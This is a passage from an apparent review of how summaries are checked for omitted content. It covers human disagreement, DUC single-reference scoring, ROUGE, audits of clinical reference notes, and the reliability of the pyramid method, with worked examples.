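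The models still did worse than people. Given an example, they reached an F1 of about 0.5 against the human data, while two people who matched clauses to summaries agreed at 0.703. Claude reached 0.709 when it also had the summaries, so under this scoring it could match clauses about as well as a person, but people did better when each clause had to be matched to the right summary. Ai and colleagues turned off the models' reasoning to save money, so these results probably understate what the models can do.

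Nakayashiki and Watanabe (2026), in *Measuring Alignment With Reader Highlights Net of Position and Length*, are more optimistic. They work for Glasp, a company whose users highlight passages on web pages, and chose 120 documents that at least a dozen people had highlighted. GPT-5.4 ranked the sentences of each document by importance. Its top fifth included 38% of the sentences that were popular with readers and 20% of unhighlighted sentences of similar length and position. The difference between these rates, calculated for each document and then averaged, was 20 percentage points. For a single human reader, scored in the same way against the other readers, it was 18 points. Claude Opus 5 scored 21 points, and a word-counting method from 1958 scored 9.

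On these pages, a model predicted what readers would highlight about as well as another reader could, but GPT-5.4 still missed 62% of the popular sentences. People also highlight sentences that no summary needs, perhaps because they like the wording. Nakayashiki and Watanabe acknowledge that their result seems to contradict the earlier one but don't resolve the conflict. Ordinary readers marking pages they chose to read may be easier to predict than experts rating questions. The prompt also matters, since changing how it framed the task changed Nakayashiki and Watanabe's own results by a factor of two.

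### Grading with a written rubric

A written standard seems to help models agree on what is important. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) had models grade details from medical consultations as critical, supporting or peripheral, so that their experiments with judges of clinical notes could separate serious omissions from trivial ones. Two frontier models agreed at a kappa of only 0.177 without a rubric, while two models given a written rubric reached 0.662.

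The whole difference can't be attributed to the rubric, because the models and the details being graded changed too. The first pair of models were successive generations of one family and graded 171 details, while the second pair came from different families and graded 683. Models from the same family would be expected to agree more, so the change of models probably didn't produce the improvement, but the second set of details may have been easier to grade. Fox and colleagues also compared the grades one family gave with and without the rubric, and the kappa was 0.39. The rubric therefore changed many of the grades, and it generally made them more severe.

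Two clinicians, one of them independent of the study, also applied the rubric to findings that already had grades. They matched the existing grade in 25 of 32 cases and were never more than one grade away. The second result is fairly weak evidence of agreement, because on a three-point scale they could only be two grades away by confusing critical with peripheral. Still, the results suggest that clinicians can use the rubric and grade findings similarly to the models.

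This kind of agreement doesn't prove that the grades are right. Two graders who follow the same rule will agree even if the rule is bad, so a hospital still has to ask whether the rubric is good.

### Is there a right answer to find?

This disagreement could mean that there is no single correct selection for the checker to find. Resnick's many equally good sets of sentences support this interpretation, as does the 55% self-agreement, because a person who chooses twice has the same knowledge and presumably much the same interests both times. If two selections are equally good, a checker who reports the difference between them as an omission is only expressing a preference.

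The other explanation is that people disagree because nobody has told them what the summary is for. Sparck Jones, who called the general-purpose summary an illusion, would have expected this. On this view, each of Rath's readers was answering a slightly different question, and perhaps a different one the second time. This explanation fits the larger overlap that Kryściński and colleagues found with guiding questions and the higher kappa with the clinical rubric. It also fits the experts' ratings. The experts agreed most about meetings and clinical trials, where summaries have fairly settled conventions, and least about the discussion sections of astrophysics papers, which people rarely summarise separately.

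The second interpretation probably explains more of the disagreement. However, the instructions that raised agreement most also supplied part of the answer, by naming facts to look for or giving rules for grading them, which weakens the evidence for this interpretation. A better experiment would test whether people select the same content when told only who the reader is and what the reader has to decide.

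Even with a clear purpose, some choices about what to include would be a matter of judgement. If five teachers summarised the footbridge report for the same school trip, all five would surely include the limit of ten people, but perhaps only two would mention the handrails. A checker would be wrong to pass a summary that left out the limit, but insisting on the handrails would only mean siding with two teachers against three. This is one reason some scoring methods weight each unit by the number of writers who included it.

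## How far can one reference summary be trusted?

An older, simpler approach uses a reference summary written by one person. The checker looks only for what the reference contains, so that person's judgement of what matters replaces the checker's own.

### The DUC procedure

The Document Understanding Conferences (DUC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched in 2001, used this method on a large scale. Research groups ran their summarising programs on the same sets of about ten news articles, and people scored the results. Nenkova and Passonneau (2004), in *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization*, describe the procedure:

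1. A person reads all the articles in a set and writes a 100-word summary, the reference.
2. Software splits the reference into units of roughly a clause each, and the tested summary into sentences.
3. For each unit of the reference, a checker marks every sentence of the tested summary that expresses any of its facts.
4. The checker estimates how much of the unit's meaning the marked sentences express together: 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100%.
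5. The average over all the units is the coverage score, a number between 0 and 1.

Suppose the reference for the footbridge report contains the inspection date, the rusted bolts and the ten-person limit. The tested summary is "An engineer looked at the bridge in March and found some rusty bolts." The checker might give 80% for the date, 60% for the bolts and 0% for the limit, for a coverage score of 0.47. The checker could score the summary this way without reading the engineer's report or knowing about the school trip. A stricter checker might give 60% for the date and 40% for the bolts, because the summary leaves out the day and the number of bolts, and the score would fall to 0.33.

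### Why one score means little

Checkers didn't always agree with themselves. Most of the programs in 2001 copied whole sentences from the source, so the same sentence could appear in several summaries, and a checker would compare it with the same reference unit more than once. Lin and Hovy (2002), in *Manual and Automatic Evaluation of Summaries*, found conflicting scores in 18% of 5,921 judgements on summaries of single documents, but in only 7.6% of judgements on summaries of several documents. The 82% self-agreement that Nenkova and Passonneau quote comes from the single-document result. The 18% and 7.6% seem to be shares of all judgements, including those on sentences a checker saw only once, so self-agreement on the repeated sentences may have been lower than 82%.

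One of Lin and Hovy's examples shows why coverage is hard to judge. The reference gave the death toll of an earthquake as 3,000 and perhaps 5,000, while the tested summary had "Thousands of people are feared dead". A checker could reasonably decide that this covers most of the reference's meaning or only some of it.

The score also depended heavily on who had written the reference. Nenkova and Passonneau report that summaries written by people could score as low as 0.1, while machine summaries, which were generally much worse at the time, could score as high as 0.5. Across 90 human summaries from 2003, Passonneau and Nenkova found an average score of 0.47, which is close to the overlap that Mitra and colleagues found between two readers' choices of paragraphs. If the score measured how much of the important content a summary included, the people who wrote those 90 summaries would have left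 out about half of it on average.

The lowest human score came from a set of articles about the 1998 crisis at Philippine Airlines. The reference summary concentrated on the strikes and the airline's deal with its unions. Another person wrote mainly about the airline's debts and its failed rescue talks with Cathay Pacific, and scored 0.10. A machine summary that began "Christmas is a sacred holiday in the Philippines" scored 0.25, apparently because it later mentioned the union dispute. When Nenkova and Passonneau compared the summary that had scored 0.10 with nine others instead of one, it ranked best of the four human summaries written for the conference.

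Harman and Over (2004), in *The Effects of Human Variation in DUC Summarization Evaluation*, separated the effect of the reference from that of the checker. When one checker scored the same 50-word summaries against two different references, the two scores differed by an average of 47.8% of the higher one. When three checkers used the same reference, the gap between the highest and lowest scores averaged 47.6%. These averages are nearly equal, but the extremes of three scores tend to be further apart than two scores are, so the reference probably mattered more than the checker.

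Some of the reference summaries had almost nothing in common. For a set of articles about US military aircraft crashes, one writer said in general terms that crashes are more common than people suspect and that investigations always follow. Another listed how many aircraft of each type had crashed each year. A summary that closely matched one of these would score badly against the other, even though both writers had read the same articles and followed the same instructions.

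The programs' typical scores over 20 sets of articles were steadier, with a correlation of 0.64 between the two references. Harman and Over concluded that the ranking of programs stays fairly constant when scores are averaged over dozens of sets, but that the scores aren't reliable for any one set. So a developer can use the averages to choose between two programs, but a reader can't use a score to tell whether a particular summary has left something out. Adding more references makes individual scores steadier too, which is the idea behind the pyramid method.

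### Counting shared words

From 2004, many researchers replaced the human checker with ROUGE, a program that counts how many of the reference's words, or short sequences of words, also appear in the tested summary. Suppose the reference is "At most ten people may cross at a time", which has nine words. "Groups of more than ten must split up" has nearly the same meaning but shares only the word "ten", so it scores 1/9, or 11%. "At ten, most people may take a long time to cross" scores 8/9, or 89%, though it leaves out the limit. ROUGE is now outdated as a way of finding omissions.

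However, researchers still use it to compare systems. *References Matter* (2025) reports that it appeared in 79% of a sample of recent summarisation papers. The same study ranked 20 systems on 100 news articles, using one randomly chosen human reference per article, then repeated the ranking with other references. The ROUGE rankings often changed considerably. The DUC rankings held up better, perhaps because human checkers can recognise the same content in different words.

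### Facts missing from the reference

Averaging over many sources evens out differences in taste between writers, but it can't correct for facts that the references tend to leave out. If the reference omits a patient's allergy, a summary that also omits it can still get full marks, and one that includes it gets no credit.

Fox and colleagues needed correct clinical notes for their experiments, so they first checked whether existing reference notes were accurate enough. They used two public collections that pair consultations with reference notes: PriMock57, in which British clinicians talk to actors playing patients, and ACI-Bench, which contains simulated American consultations. They had a language model compare each note with its transcript, list every discrepancy, and mark as material those that could change how somebody understood or treated the patient.

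| | PriMock57 | ACI-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Notes audited | 53 | 45 |
| Notes with at least one material discrepancy | 53 | 45 |
| Material discrepancies per note | 10.7 | 7.1 |
| Material missing facts per note | 5.8 | 4.1 |

Missing facts made up more than half of the material discrepancies in both collections. The rest were errors, statements that the transcript didn't support, and uncertain judgments presented as certain. In one consultation, the clinician thought the patient had "a little contusion", and the note recorded this as a definite diagnosis.

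The 100% figure is less alarming than it looks. Fox and colleagues point out that a single model did the auditing and applied a strict standard, and that the PriMock57 notes are brief by design, which increases the number of missing facts. They then had a model repair the notes, and 17 of the 98 still failed the strictest checks after up to two rounds of correction. This suggests that few clinicians could have written a note that passed.

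In support of the audit, Fox and colleagues report that their fact-extraction software had recovered 646 of 650 facts that people had listed for other consultations, so it rarely misses what people consider necessary. But it also listed about 42 required facts per consultation where people had listed 24, so its standard for a complete note seems higher than theirs. The audit therefore has the same weakness as the audited references, because it too depends on a judgement, here made by a model, about which facts matter. It still gives good reason not to treat the PriMock57 notes as complete, since 345 of their 1,030 discrepancies, a total that includes minor ones, received the highest grade of severity.

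### Comparing references with newer models

A summary that is better than the reference may score lower because of what it gets right. In *A Large-Scale Multi-Dimensional Empirical Study of LLMs for Conversation Summarization*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026) found that this could happen often. They listed the key facts for 1,800 conversations and measured how many appeared in summaries from 28 models and in the human references that came with the conversations.

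| Type of conversation | Key facts per conversation | Covered by human reference | Covered by GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meeting | 19.5 | 15.1% | 80.7% |
| Media interview | 15.1 | 17.7% | 70.1% |
| Customer service | 9.9 | 32.3% | 91.1% |
| Daily life | 8.6 | 38.7% | 81.8% |
| Screenplay | 17.6 | 49.1% | 75.1% |
| Healthcare | 21.4 | 81.8% | 91.2% |
| All | 15.4 | 39.1% | 81.7% |

Even the weakest model, GPT-4.1-nano, covered 42.6% of the facts overall, slightly more than the references did. But the comparison favours the models in two ways. First, the researchers asked them only to summarise the conversation, with no length limit, whereas many of the human writers had to be brief or follow a particular collection's conventions. Second, a model drafted the lists of key facts. People reviewed only the facts that this model later marked as doubtful, so about 94% of the final entries were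 included without a human decision. The models may score well partly because they pick out the same kinds of facts as the model that drafted the lists.

The healthcare result is probably the most informative, because it draws partly on the two collections that Fox and colleagues audited. A reference that covers 81.8% of 21.4 key facts leaves out about four, close to the four to six material missing facts per note in the audit. Both figures depend on models' judgements of importance, but the two teams reached similar numbers by different methods.

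Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026), in *Summarization is Not Dead Yet*, reached the opposite conclusion about references in general. They compared human references with summaries by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three other recent models on five collections, which included very long documents, groups of related articles and texts in many languages. People who didn't know the source of each summary ranked the reference above any given model's summary in 66% to 90% of cases. They also rated the references more informative and more faithful to the source text, but found the GPT and Claude summaries more coherent. The human advantage in informativeness and faithfulness grew when the researchers commissioned new human summaries.

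The two studies used different sources and different tests. The raters in the second study gave each summary a general score for informativeness rather than checking it against a list of facts, so their ratings don't show how much any reference left out. A reference could be more informative than every model summary and still lack something important. The quality of a reference also seems to depend heavily on who wrote it and for what purpose. In Zhou and colleagues' data, the clinical notes covered more than five times the share of key facts that the meeting summaries did.

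On some collections, people and models may write about equally good summaries. For *References Matter*, three graduate students rated summaries of 48 documents of many kinds without knowing who or what had written each summary. On relevance, the quality closest to choosing the right content, the human summaries averaged 4.22 out of 5, and the averages of four models from 2024 ranged from 4.07 to 4.26.

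Some researchers have therefore started using model summaries as references. *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) does this because the original references in news collections are often poor and a large model can write hundreds of new ones in a few hours. The new references may well be better, but the scores then measure how closely a small model's choices match a large model's. If the large model regularly leaves out a certain kind of fact, a small model that does the same won't score lower for it. Because models select facts so consistently, such gaps could easily persist across a whole collection.

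### When no reference exists

A hospital could pay clinicians to write references for a few hundred consultations and use them to choose between two note-writing systems. Averages are most useful for comparisons like this. The comparison would also give the hospital a rough idea of how often each system leaves out something a clinician would include.

Once the hospital starts using the system, the notes it produces have no references. A reference would be a good note of the new consultation, and if a clinician had already written one, nobody would need the system's version. Fox and colleagues make a similar point about their experiments, where they can compare a judge's scores for a flawed note and the intact version of the same note, but in real use there is never an intact version. The checker has only the transcript and the new note, and must again decide what was important.

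## How does the pyramid method score coverage, and how reliable is it?

The pyramid method compares a new summary with several reference summaries of the same source, each written by a different person. The new summary earns credit for each fact it shares with them, and a fact that more of them include is treated as more important and earns more credit. Nenkova and Passonneau proposed the method in 2004 to replace the single reference summary used in the DUC evaluations, and *The Pyramid Method* (Nenkova, Passonneau and McKeown, 2007) gave a fuller account.

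Nenkova and Passonneau thought that people could not reliably judge importance when asked, so they based the weights on what people include when they write summaries.

### Building the pyramid

The pyramid method starts with several human reference summaries of the same source. Annotators compare them to find pieces of meaning that recur. Each piece becomes a summary content unit (SCU), weighted by how many of the summaries express it.

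Nenkova and colleagues illustrate this with six summaries of news articles about an industrial espionage case. Jose Ignacio Lopez, a purchasing chief at General Motors (GM), had left for Volkswagen (VW). One summary has the plain sentence "He left GM for VW in March 1993." Another mentions VW's hiring of Lopez as a production director, and a third has Lopez and seven other executives moving to VW overnight. A fourth refers only to Lopez's "alleged recruitment", and the annotator has to work out from the rest of that summary that VW did the recruiting. All six express the move, and three of them also date it, which gives two units:

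- Lopez left GM for VW (weight 6)
- Lopez changed employers in March 1993 (weight 3)

One of the three dates is more exact than the others, 16 March, but the annotators still treated all three as the same unit. Decisions like this come up constantly, and the method leaves them to the annotator's judgement. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Find sentences in different summaries that resemble each other in meaning.
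2. Mark the words in each that express the same thing. They needn't be next to each other, and a unit can be as small as a date but no larger than a clause.
3. Write a label for the shared meaning, and revise it as more summaries come in.
4. Count the summaries that express the unit. This is its weight.
5. Divide whatever appears in only one summary into clauses, each of which becomes a unit of weight 1.
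6. Sort the units into tiers by weight, with the heaviest at the top.

The result is usually narrow at the top and wide at the bottom, hence the name. *Applying the Pyramid Method in DUC 2005*, by Passonneau, Nenkova and colleagues, describes 20 pyramids, each built from seven 250-word summaries. The average pyramid had 120 units, of which only 2 appeared in all seven summaries and 73 appeared in one.

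An ideal summary of a given size takes its units from the top tier first and moves down a tier only when the one above is used up. If the top tier has two units and the next has four, an ideal summary of four units contains both of the top ones and any two of the four below. There are six ways to choose those two, so writers can choose partly different content and still get full marks. The method therefore allows for Resnick's view that an article may have many equally good sets of representative sentences.

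### Two ways to score a summary

To score a new summary, a checker marks every unit of the pyramid that the summary expresses. If n is the number of references and Dᵢ is the number of marked units with weight i, the summary's total weight is

**D = (1 × D₁) + (2 × D₂) + … + (n × Dₙ)**

Anything in the summary that is not in the pyramid has a weight of 0. The total is hard to interpret alone, so the checker divides it by Max, the highest total that any summary of X units could reach. If |Tᵢ| is the number of units in the tier with weight i, and j is the lowest tier that an ideal summary of X units has to draw on, then

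**Max = Σ (i × |Tᵢ|) + j × (X − Σ |Tᵢ|)**

where both sums cover only the tiers above j. The first part is the weight of the tiers that the ideal summary uses up, and the second fills the remaining places from tier j.

Both of the method's scores equal D / Max, and they differ only in the choice of X. For the original score, X is the number of units in the summary under test, including any outside the pyramid. For the modified score, X is the average number of units in the references.

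Suppose four clinicians summarise a patient's hospital record, and an annotator finds 21 different units in their summaries. The weights add up to 40, so the four summaries average 10 units each. A new summary has seven units, including one that none of the clinicians mentioned.

| Weight | Units in the pyramid | Units in the new summary | Ideal summary of 7 units | Ideal summary of 10 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
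| 4 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 (outside the pyramid) | – | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total weight** | **40** | **15** | **22** | **28** |

The original score is 15/22 = 0.68, and the modified score is 15/28 = 0.54.

The original score measures how well a summary uses its space, so a very short summary can score very well. A summary containing only one fact of weight 4 would get a perfect score of 4/4, but its modified score would be 4/28, or 0.14. Anyone interested in omissions therefore needs the modified score, which compares the summary with what a typical writer included.

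The modified score also takes less work. For the original score, the checker has to divide any summary content that isn't in the pyramid into units and count them, and the volunteers who did this for DUC in 2005 were unsure how to divide it. The organisers dropped the original score the next year, as Passonneau, McKeown and colleagues report in *Applying the Pyramid Method in the 2006 Document Understanding Conference*.

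### What one missing fact costs

Suppose the weight-1 fact in the new summary is the patient's allergy to penicillin, which three of the four clinicians didn't mention. If the new summary had also left it out, D would be 14 and the modified score would be 14/28 = 0.50, a loss of 1/28, or about 0.036.

Nenkova and colleagues treat two summaries as about equally informative if their scores differ by less than 0.06. They chose this threshold because scores changed by about that much when a different person did the annotation, and because pairs of summaries they could not clearly tell apart, however many reference summaries they used, differed by less than that. They derived it from original scores for 100-word news summaries, so it may not apply to modified scores for a hospital record, though modified scores varied between checkers by a similar amount. By this standard, the summaries with and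 without the allergy are about equally informative.

The original score rises when the summary omits the allergy. The summary then has six units, for which Max is 20, so the score is 14/20, or 0.70. Most of the writers also left out the allergy, so the remaining units appear, on average, in more of the writers' summaries.

A summary could also get a perfect modified score of 1 and leave out the allergy, because the ideal ten-unit summary in the table contains none of the weight-1 facts.

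In a large pyramid, even a fact that every writer included may make little difference to the score. The average pyramid in 2005 had 2 units of weight 7, 3 of weight 6, 5 of weight 5, 7 of weight 4 and 10 of weight 3, with many more below. Its weights added up to 224, so each of the seven references had about 32 units, which makes Max about 125. Leaving out a fact that all seven writers included would therefore lower the score by 7/125, or 0.056, which is also just below the threshold.

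In their report on that evaluation, however, Passonneau and colleagues define the average length as the number of different units in the pyramid divided by the number of references. This gives 17 units instead of 32, so the same fact is worth about 0.08. The choice doesn't change the ranking of summaries of the same source, because they all share one Max, but it makes comparing modified scores from different papers risky.

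A checker can learn more from the pyramid by looking at which units are missing. In the hospital example, the new summary lacks one fact of weight 4 and two of weight 3, so the checker would start with those. Nenkova and Passonneau consider this kind of diagnosis one of the method's main strengths, and a DUC coverage score or a count of shared words can't offer it in the same form. It works well for facts that most writers noticed, but the new summary also lacks nine of the ten weight-1 facts, and the checker can't tell from the pyramid which of those omissions are dangerous and which are trivial.

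Weighting by popularity assumes, as Nenkova and colleagues acknowledge, that the writers are equally capable and good at summarising. It also seems to favour facts that are general, or at least understandable without context. Passonneau and colleagues noticed that heavy units in the 2006 pyramids tended to be of this kind, while light ones were more specific and often depended on other units. All four writers on one set of articles included the crash of EgyptAir Flight 990, but only one mentioned that the tail elevators were in an uneven position, which pointed to a possible malfunction. In a set about osteoarthritis, "Exercise helps arthritis" had a weight of 4, and the apparent benefit of a type of knee surgery had a weight of 1. Those weights seem about right for a general reader, but an accident investigator or a patient considering surgery would want them reversed.

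A pyramid could reflect such a purpose if the people writing the reference summaries knew about it. The DUC writers in 2005 and 2006 had a question to answer, but it was usually broad, such as what treatments people had tried for osteoarthritis and with what results. The writers still had to decide most of what to include.

### Do two annotators build the same pyramid?

Nenkova and Passonneau each annotated the same four summaries of articles about the crisis at Philippine Airlines. To measure their agreement, they treated each word as an item and the unit it belonged to as its category, with partial credit for units that overlapped. Alpha was 0.81. When they used the two annotations to score the four summaries, three of the scores differed by 0.03 or less and the fourth by 0.08.

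This is a good result, but it comes from one set of summaries and the two people who invented the method. Other annotators might interpret the instructions differently. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, extended the test to five pairs of pyramids whose annotators worked independently, and argued that no fixed level of agreement is good enough for every purpose. Agreement is high enough when the remaining disagreements don't change the results that people want to use.

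Differences between annotators apparently don't change how the pyramid method ranks systems. Passonneau (2009), in *Formal and functional assessment of the pyramid method for summary content evaluation*, compared rankings from two separate rounds of work on the 2003 DUC data, with different people building the pyramids and different people matching the summaries to them. The two rankings were essentially the same. This is a more demanding test than comparing two pyramids, because errors could enter at both steps. However, rankings can stay the same even when annotators disagree about many individual facts.

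A similar project shows more clearly where annotators disagree. Teufel and van Halteren (2004), in *Evaluating information content by factoid analysis*, divided summaries into "factoids", which are similar to SCUs but usually smaller. They split a piece of meaning only if at least one summary contained part of it without the rest. For instance, "The police have arrested a white Dutch man" contains five factoids: there was an arrest, the police made it, and the suspect was white, Dutch and male. If every summary that called the suspect Dutch had also called him a man, and vice versa, "Dutch" and "male" would have been a single factoid.

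Teufel and van Halteren each drew up a list of factoids from 20 summaries of an article about Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. Their agreement on the lists was 0.70 (kappa), rising to 0.81 after each had seen the discrepancies and corrected slips without discussing them. In one typical disagreement, one annotator had a single factoid for Iraq's promise to leave soon or when the situation stabilised, while the other had two. When they marked which factoids from an agreed list appeared in each summary, their kappa was 0.87 even before corrections. So deciding what the units are seems harder than recognising them afterwards, at least for two people who know the list well.

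Splitting a unit also affects the score. If an annotator divided Lopez's move into leaving GM and joining VW, a summary that mentioned the move would get 12 points instead of 6. Max would change too, so the effect on the final score is usually smaller, but the move would still count for more relative to the rest of the pyramid. The 2006 guidelines were meant to make such choices more uniform. Annotators were to split certain heavy units, so that checkers would know how to score a summary that expressed only half of one, and to look for ways to merge units of weight 1 with others.

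### Do two checkers find the same units?

The largest test of matching comes from DUC 2005. For each of 20 sets of articles, 25 systems and two people each produced a 250-word summary. A team at Columbia University built the pyramids, and volunteers, mostly from the groups taking part, matched the summaries to them. For six of the sets, two volunteers independently matched all the summaries, which gave 162 summaries with two scores each.

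The volunteers had no training in the method and little time. The pyramids for those six sets contained between 88 and 171 units, and a checker had to consider each one for every summary. Agreement on which units a summary expressed ranged from an alpha of 0.49 to 0.68, depending on the pair. The two volunteers' scores agreed better, with correlations of 0.76 to 0.95. On average, their scores for the same summary differed by 0.062 for the original score and 0.056 for the modified one.

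One pair of annotators differed noticeably more than the others, with average modified scores about 0.10 apart. One of the two had been short of time and had not run the program that checks annotations for consistency. Nenkova and colleagues reasonably expect that training, or having someone else review the annotations, would reduce such differences.

The scores agree better than the lists of units partly because mistakes can cancel out. If one checker finds a unit of weight 4, and another misses it but finds two units of weight 2 that the first missed, their totals are the same. This does no harm when comparing systems, but it is a serious problem when looking for omissions, because the two checkers would report different facts as missing.

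The correlations of 0.76 to 0.95 are probably also inflated, because they seem to include the two human summaries in each set, which scored far above the others. Nenkova and colleagues point out that such outliers raise correlations, and they left the human summaries out when they compared different evaluation methods.

A difference of 0.056 was also large compared with the spread of scores that year. The systems' average modified scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.20, so changing who checked a single summary shifted its score by more than a third of the gap between the worst and best systems. These shifts mostly even out over 20 sets of articles.

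Most of the units in a pyramid have a weight of 1, so leaving them out would make matching much quicker. For one set of articles, a third volunteer used a pyramid without them. This volunteer agreed with one of the first two about as well as those two agreed with each other, but less well with the second, who seems to have been less careful in general. Passonneau and colleagues concluded that the smaller pyramid did not make the matching worse. But the third volunteer's scores were less consistent with the others', and a checker who used this shortcut would never look for the penicillin allergy.

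### How many references are enough?

A pyramid built from one reference has a single tier, so it has all the problems of a single reference. To find out how many references are needed to solve them, Nenkova and Passonneau took three sets of articles from DUC 2003, each with four 100-word summaries, and had students write six more for each set. They could then score any summary against the other nine and see how the score changed with fewer references.

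The Philippine Airlines set shows how misleading a small pyramid can be. When each of the four original summaries was scored against the other three, the results were 0.76, 0.67, 0.59 and 0.43. Against all nine others, the same four summaries scored 0.52, 0.56, 0.60 and 0.63, which is exactly the opposite order. The summary that dropped from first place to last had included three-quarters of the facts that the three references shared. It had only a third of the facts that at least six of the nine references included. Four important ones were missing:

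- the airline asked Cathay Pacific for help;
- the talks collapsed;
- they collapsed partly because the airline refused to cut jobs;
- President Estrada brokered a deal that ended the strike.

All four facts were already in the smaller pyramid, but with low weights. A checker with only three references would have considered them minor omissions.

Nenkova and colleagues then compared pairs of summaries, treating the nine-reference scores as correct. Scores from a smaller pyramid could separate two summaries that were about equal, fail to separate two that were different, or put the worse one ahead. They also ranked five summaries of the same articles using pyramids of different sizes and compared each ranking with the nine-reference one.

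| References | Equal pairs that look different | Different pairs that look equal | Pairs in the wrong order | Total error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 23% | 8% | 35% | 0.41 |
| 2 | 27% | 23% | 3% | 26% | 0.65 |
| 3 | 16% | 19% | 1% | 18% | 0.77 |
| 4 | 9% | 17% | 0% | 14% | 0.87 |
| 5 | 5% | 14% | 0% | 10% | 1.00 |

With four or five references, most of the remaining errors are failures to distinguish summaries that differ, the mildest kind of error for most purposes. Nenkova and colleagues therefore recommend four or five as a compromise between stability and labour. DUC used seven references per pyramid in 2005 and four in 2006.

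The evidence for this number is thin. It comes from three sets of news articles, which the researchers picked because one had the highest scores in the DUC evaluation and the other two had the lowest. The perfect correlation with five references is based on just three pyramids, each used to rank five summaries. Some of the agreement also arises because every reference in the smaller pyramids is also in the nine-reference pyramid. Two pyramids made from different groups of five writers would presumably agree less.

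Teufel and van Halteren came to a very different answer, recommending 20 to 30 reference summaries. They repeatedly drew two random samples from their 20 summaries of the Kuwait article, used each sample to weight the factoids, and compared the resulting rankings of 36 summaries. The average correlation between rankings was only 0.76 with ten summaries in each sample, and it didn't exceed 0.9 until each sample had 19.

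Nenkova and colleagues attribute the gap to the strictness of rank correlation, which counts every change of order, however small the difference in scores. Suppose six systems score 0.69, 0.68, 0.67, 0.66, 0.65 and 0.64 on one pyramid and exactly the reverse on another. The rank correlation is −1, the worst possible, yet by the 0.06 rule all six are equally good on both pyramids. This is a fair point, and four or five references may well be enough to separate clearly better summaries from clearly worse ones. But Teufel and van Halteren also wanted to use their list to tell developers which vital facts a system had left out, and they expected this feedback to be reliable only with 20 to 30 references.

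### A list that keeps growing

Stable scores don't require a complete list of units, because the heavy units dominate the total and tend to appear early. The list keeps growing as more writers are added. For the 100-word summaries from 2003, Nenkova and Passonneau found 34 to 40 different units in four summaries and about 60 in ten, with each extra writer still adding about four.

Van Halteren and Teufel (2003), in *Examining the consensus between human summaries*, collected 50 summaries, each about 100 words long, of a BBC report of about 600 words on the killing of the Dutch politician Pim Fortuyn. Each summary contained between 32 and 55 factoids, and all 50 together contained 256. Only three factoids appeared in every summary, and they amount to the statement that Fortuyn was murdered. To reach about 100 words, a consensus summary had to include every factoid that at least 30% of the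 writers had mentioned.

The number of factoids showed no sign of levelling off in either of Teufel and van Halteren's collections. In the later study, they found two causes that seemed about equally important. New writers brought in new facts, and they also mentioned parts of existing factoids, which forced the annotators to split those factoids.

Some of the growth came from mistakes. Of the 256 factoids, 87 were not in the BBC report. A few of these were true and came from the writers' own knowledge, but others were false, such as the claim that the police had arrested the suspect at the scene. Most of the writers were students working in a second language, so other groups would probably make fewer errors. Still, the pyramid procedure compares summaries only with one another, not with the source, so an error that two or three writers share would get a higher weight than a true fact that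 only one of them included.

A small group of writers can easily miss something. If one writer in five would mention a certain fact, the chance that none of four writers mentions it is 0.8⁴, or 41%. With ten writers it is 11%, and with 25 it is less than 1%. Having few writers also makes the weights uncertain. A fact that half of all writers would include has a 31% chance of appearing in at most one of four references, where it would look like a personal preference.

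A summary that expresses every unit in the pyramid contains everything that these writers chose to include. As with a single reference, it gets no credit for a fact that none of them mentioned, so a pyramid is not what Chen and colleagues call a certificate of coverage.

### Ranking systems and passing a single summary

The method works well for comparing summarization systems, which is how DUC used it. Across 20 sets of articles in 2005, the systems' modified pyramid scores correlated at 0.81 and 0.90 with the ratings of two NIST assessors, who had judged how well each summary responded to the question. The assessors' ratings correlated at 0.83 with each other, so the pyramid scores matched the assessors about as well as the assessors matched one another.

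Differences between systems were hard to establish that year. A strict statistical test showed only that 13 of the 25 systems were better than the weakest one and that two of those were also better than the second-weakest. In 2006, with four references instead of seven, the same kind of test showed that the two best systems were better than 17 others. Passonneau and colleagues attribute the clearer differences to better systems and more careful annotation. In the 2009 assessment of three years of DUC data, Passonneau found that the method had more than enough statistical power to tell systems apart in each year.

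But a system's overall rank can be a poor guide to how its individual summaries score. On the easiest set of articles in 2006, about the crash of a Concorde, two summaries scored above 0.50, one from one of the best systems and the other from an average one. On one of the hardest sets, about former President Carter's international work, the top four included one of the lowest-ranked systems and another close to the bottom.

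No single score could serve as a pass mark either. Summaries averaged 0.36 on the Concorde articles and 0.07 on the osteoarthritis articles, so a score of 0.20 would be poor for one and excellent for the other. Even the human summaries in 2005 averaged less than 0.5 on the modified score, though their writers presumably had good reason to leave out most of the missing content.

Averaging also hides differences between methods of evaluation. Across the 25 systems in 2005, pyramid scores had a correlation of 0.90 with a version of ROUGE that counts shared pairs of words. But when Nenkova and Passonneau ranked five human summaries of the same articles by counting the words each shared with five references, the ranking had an average correlation of only 0.33 with that of the nine-reference pyramid. A developer comparing systems could perhaps use either the pyramid or word counts. The two methods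 would often rank a pair of individual summaries differently, and the pyramid is more trustworthy there because it compares meanings.

The pyramid method gets this advantage by having several people do the writer's job. In 2005, an average set contained 30 articles of 720 words, or about 22,000 words in total. Seven people summarised each set, and annotators compared the seven summaries to build the pyramid. Only then could a volunteer score the first system. The effort is worthwhile when the same pyramid is used to score 25 systems. Researchers have since tried to automate the annotation, but the method still needs reference summaries.

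For a single new document, such as a hospital note that somebody needs today, all the work goes into scoring one summary. Four or five clinicians would have to write their own notes before anyone could score it, and by Teufel and van Halteren's estimate, a trustworthy list of its omissions would require at least 20 such notes.

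## Can language models write and match the content units?

Pyramid scoring would be practical for everyday use if software could replace the people who do it. The software would have to write the content list, which means deciding what is important, and then make a presence check for each unit, which means deciding whether the summary expresses it. Language models now do the presence checks fairly well. The content lists they write are good enough to compare summarising systems, but much less reliable for finding what one summary left out.

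### Early attempts to automate the pyramid

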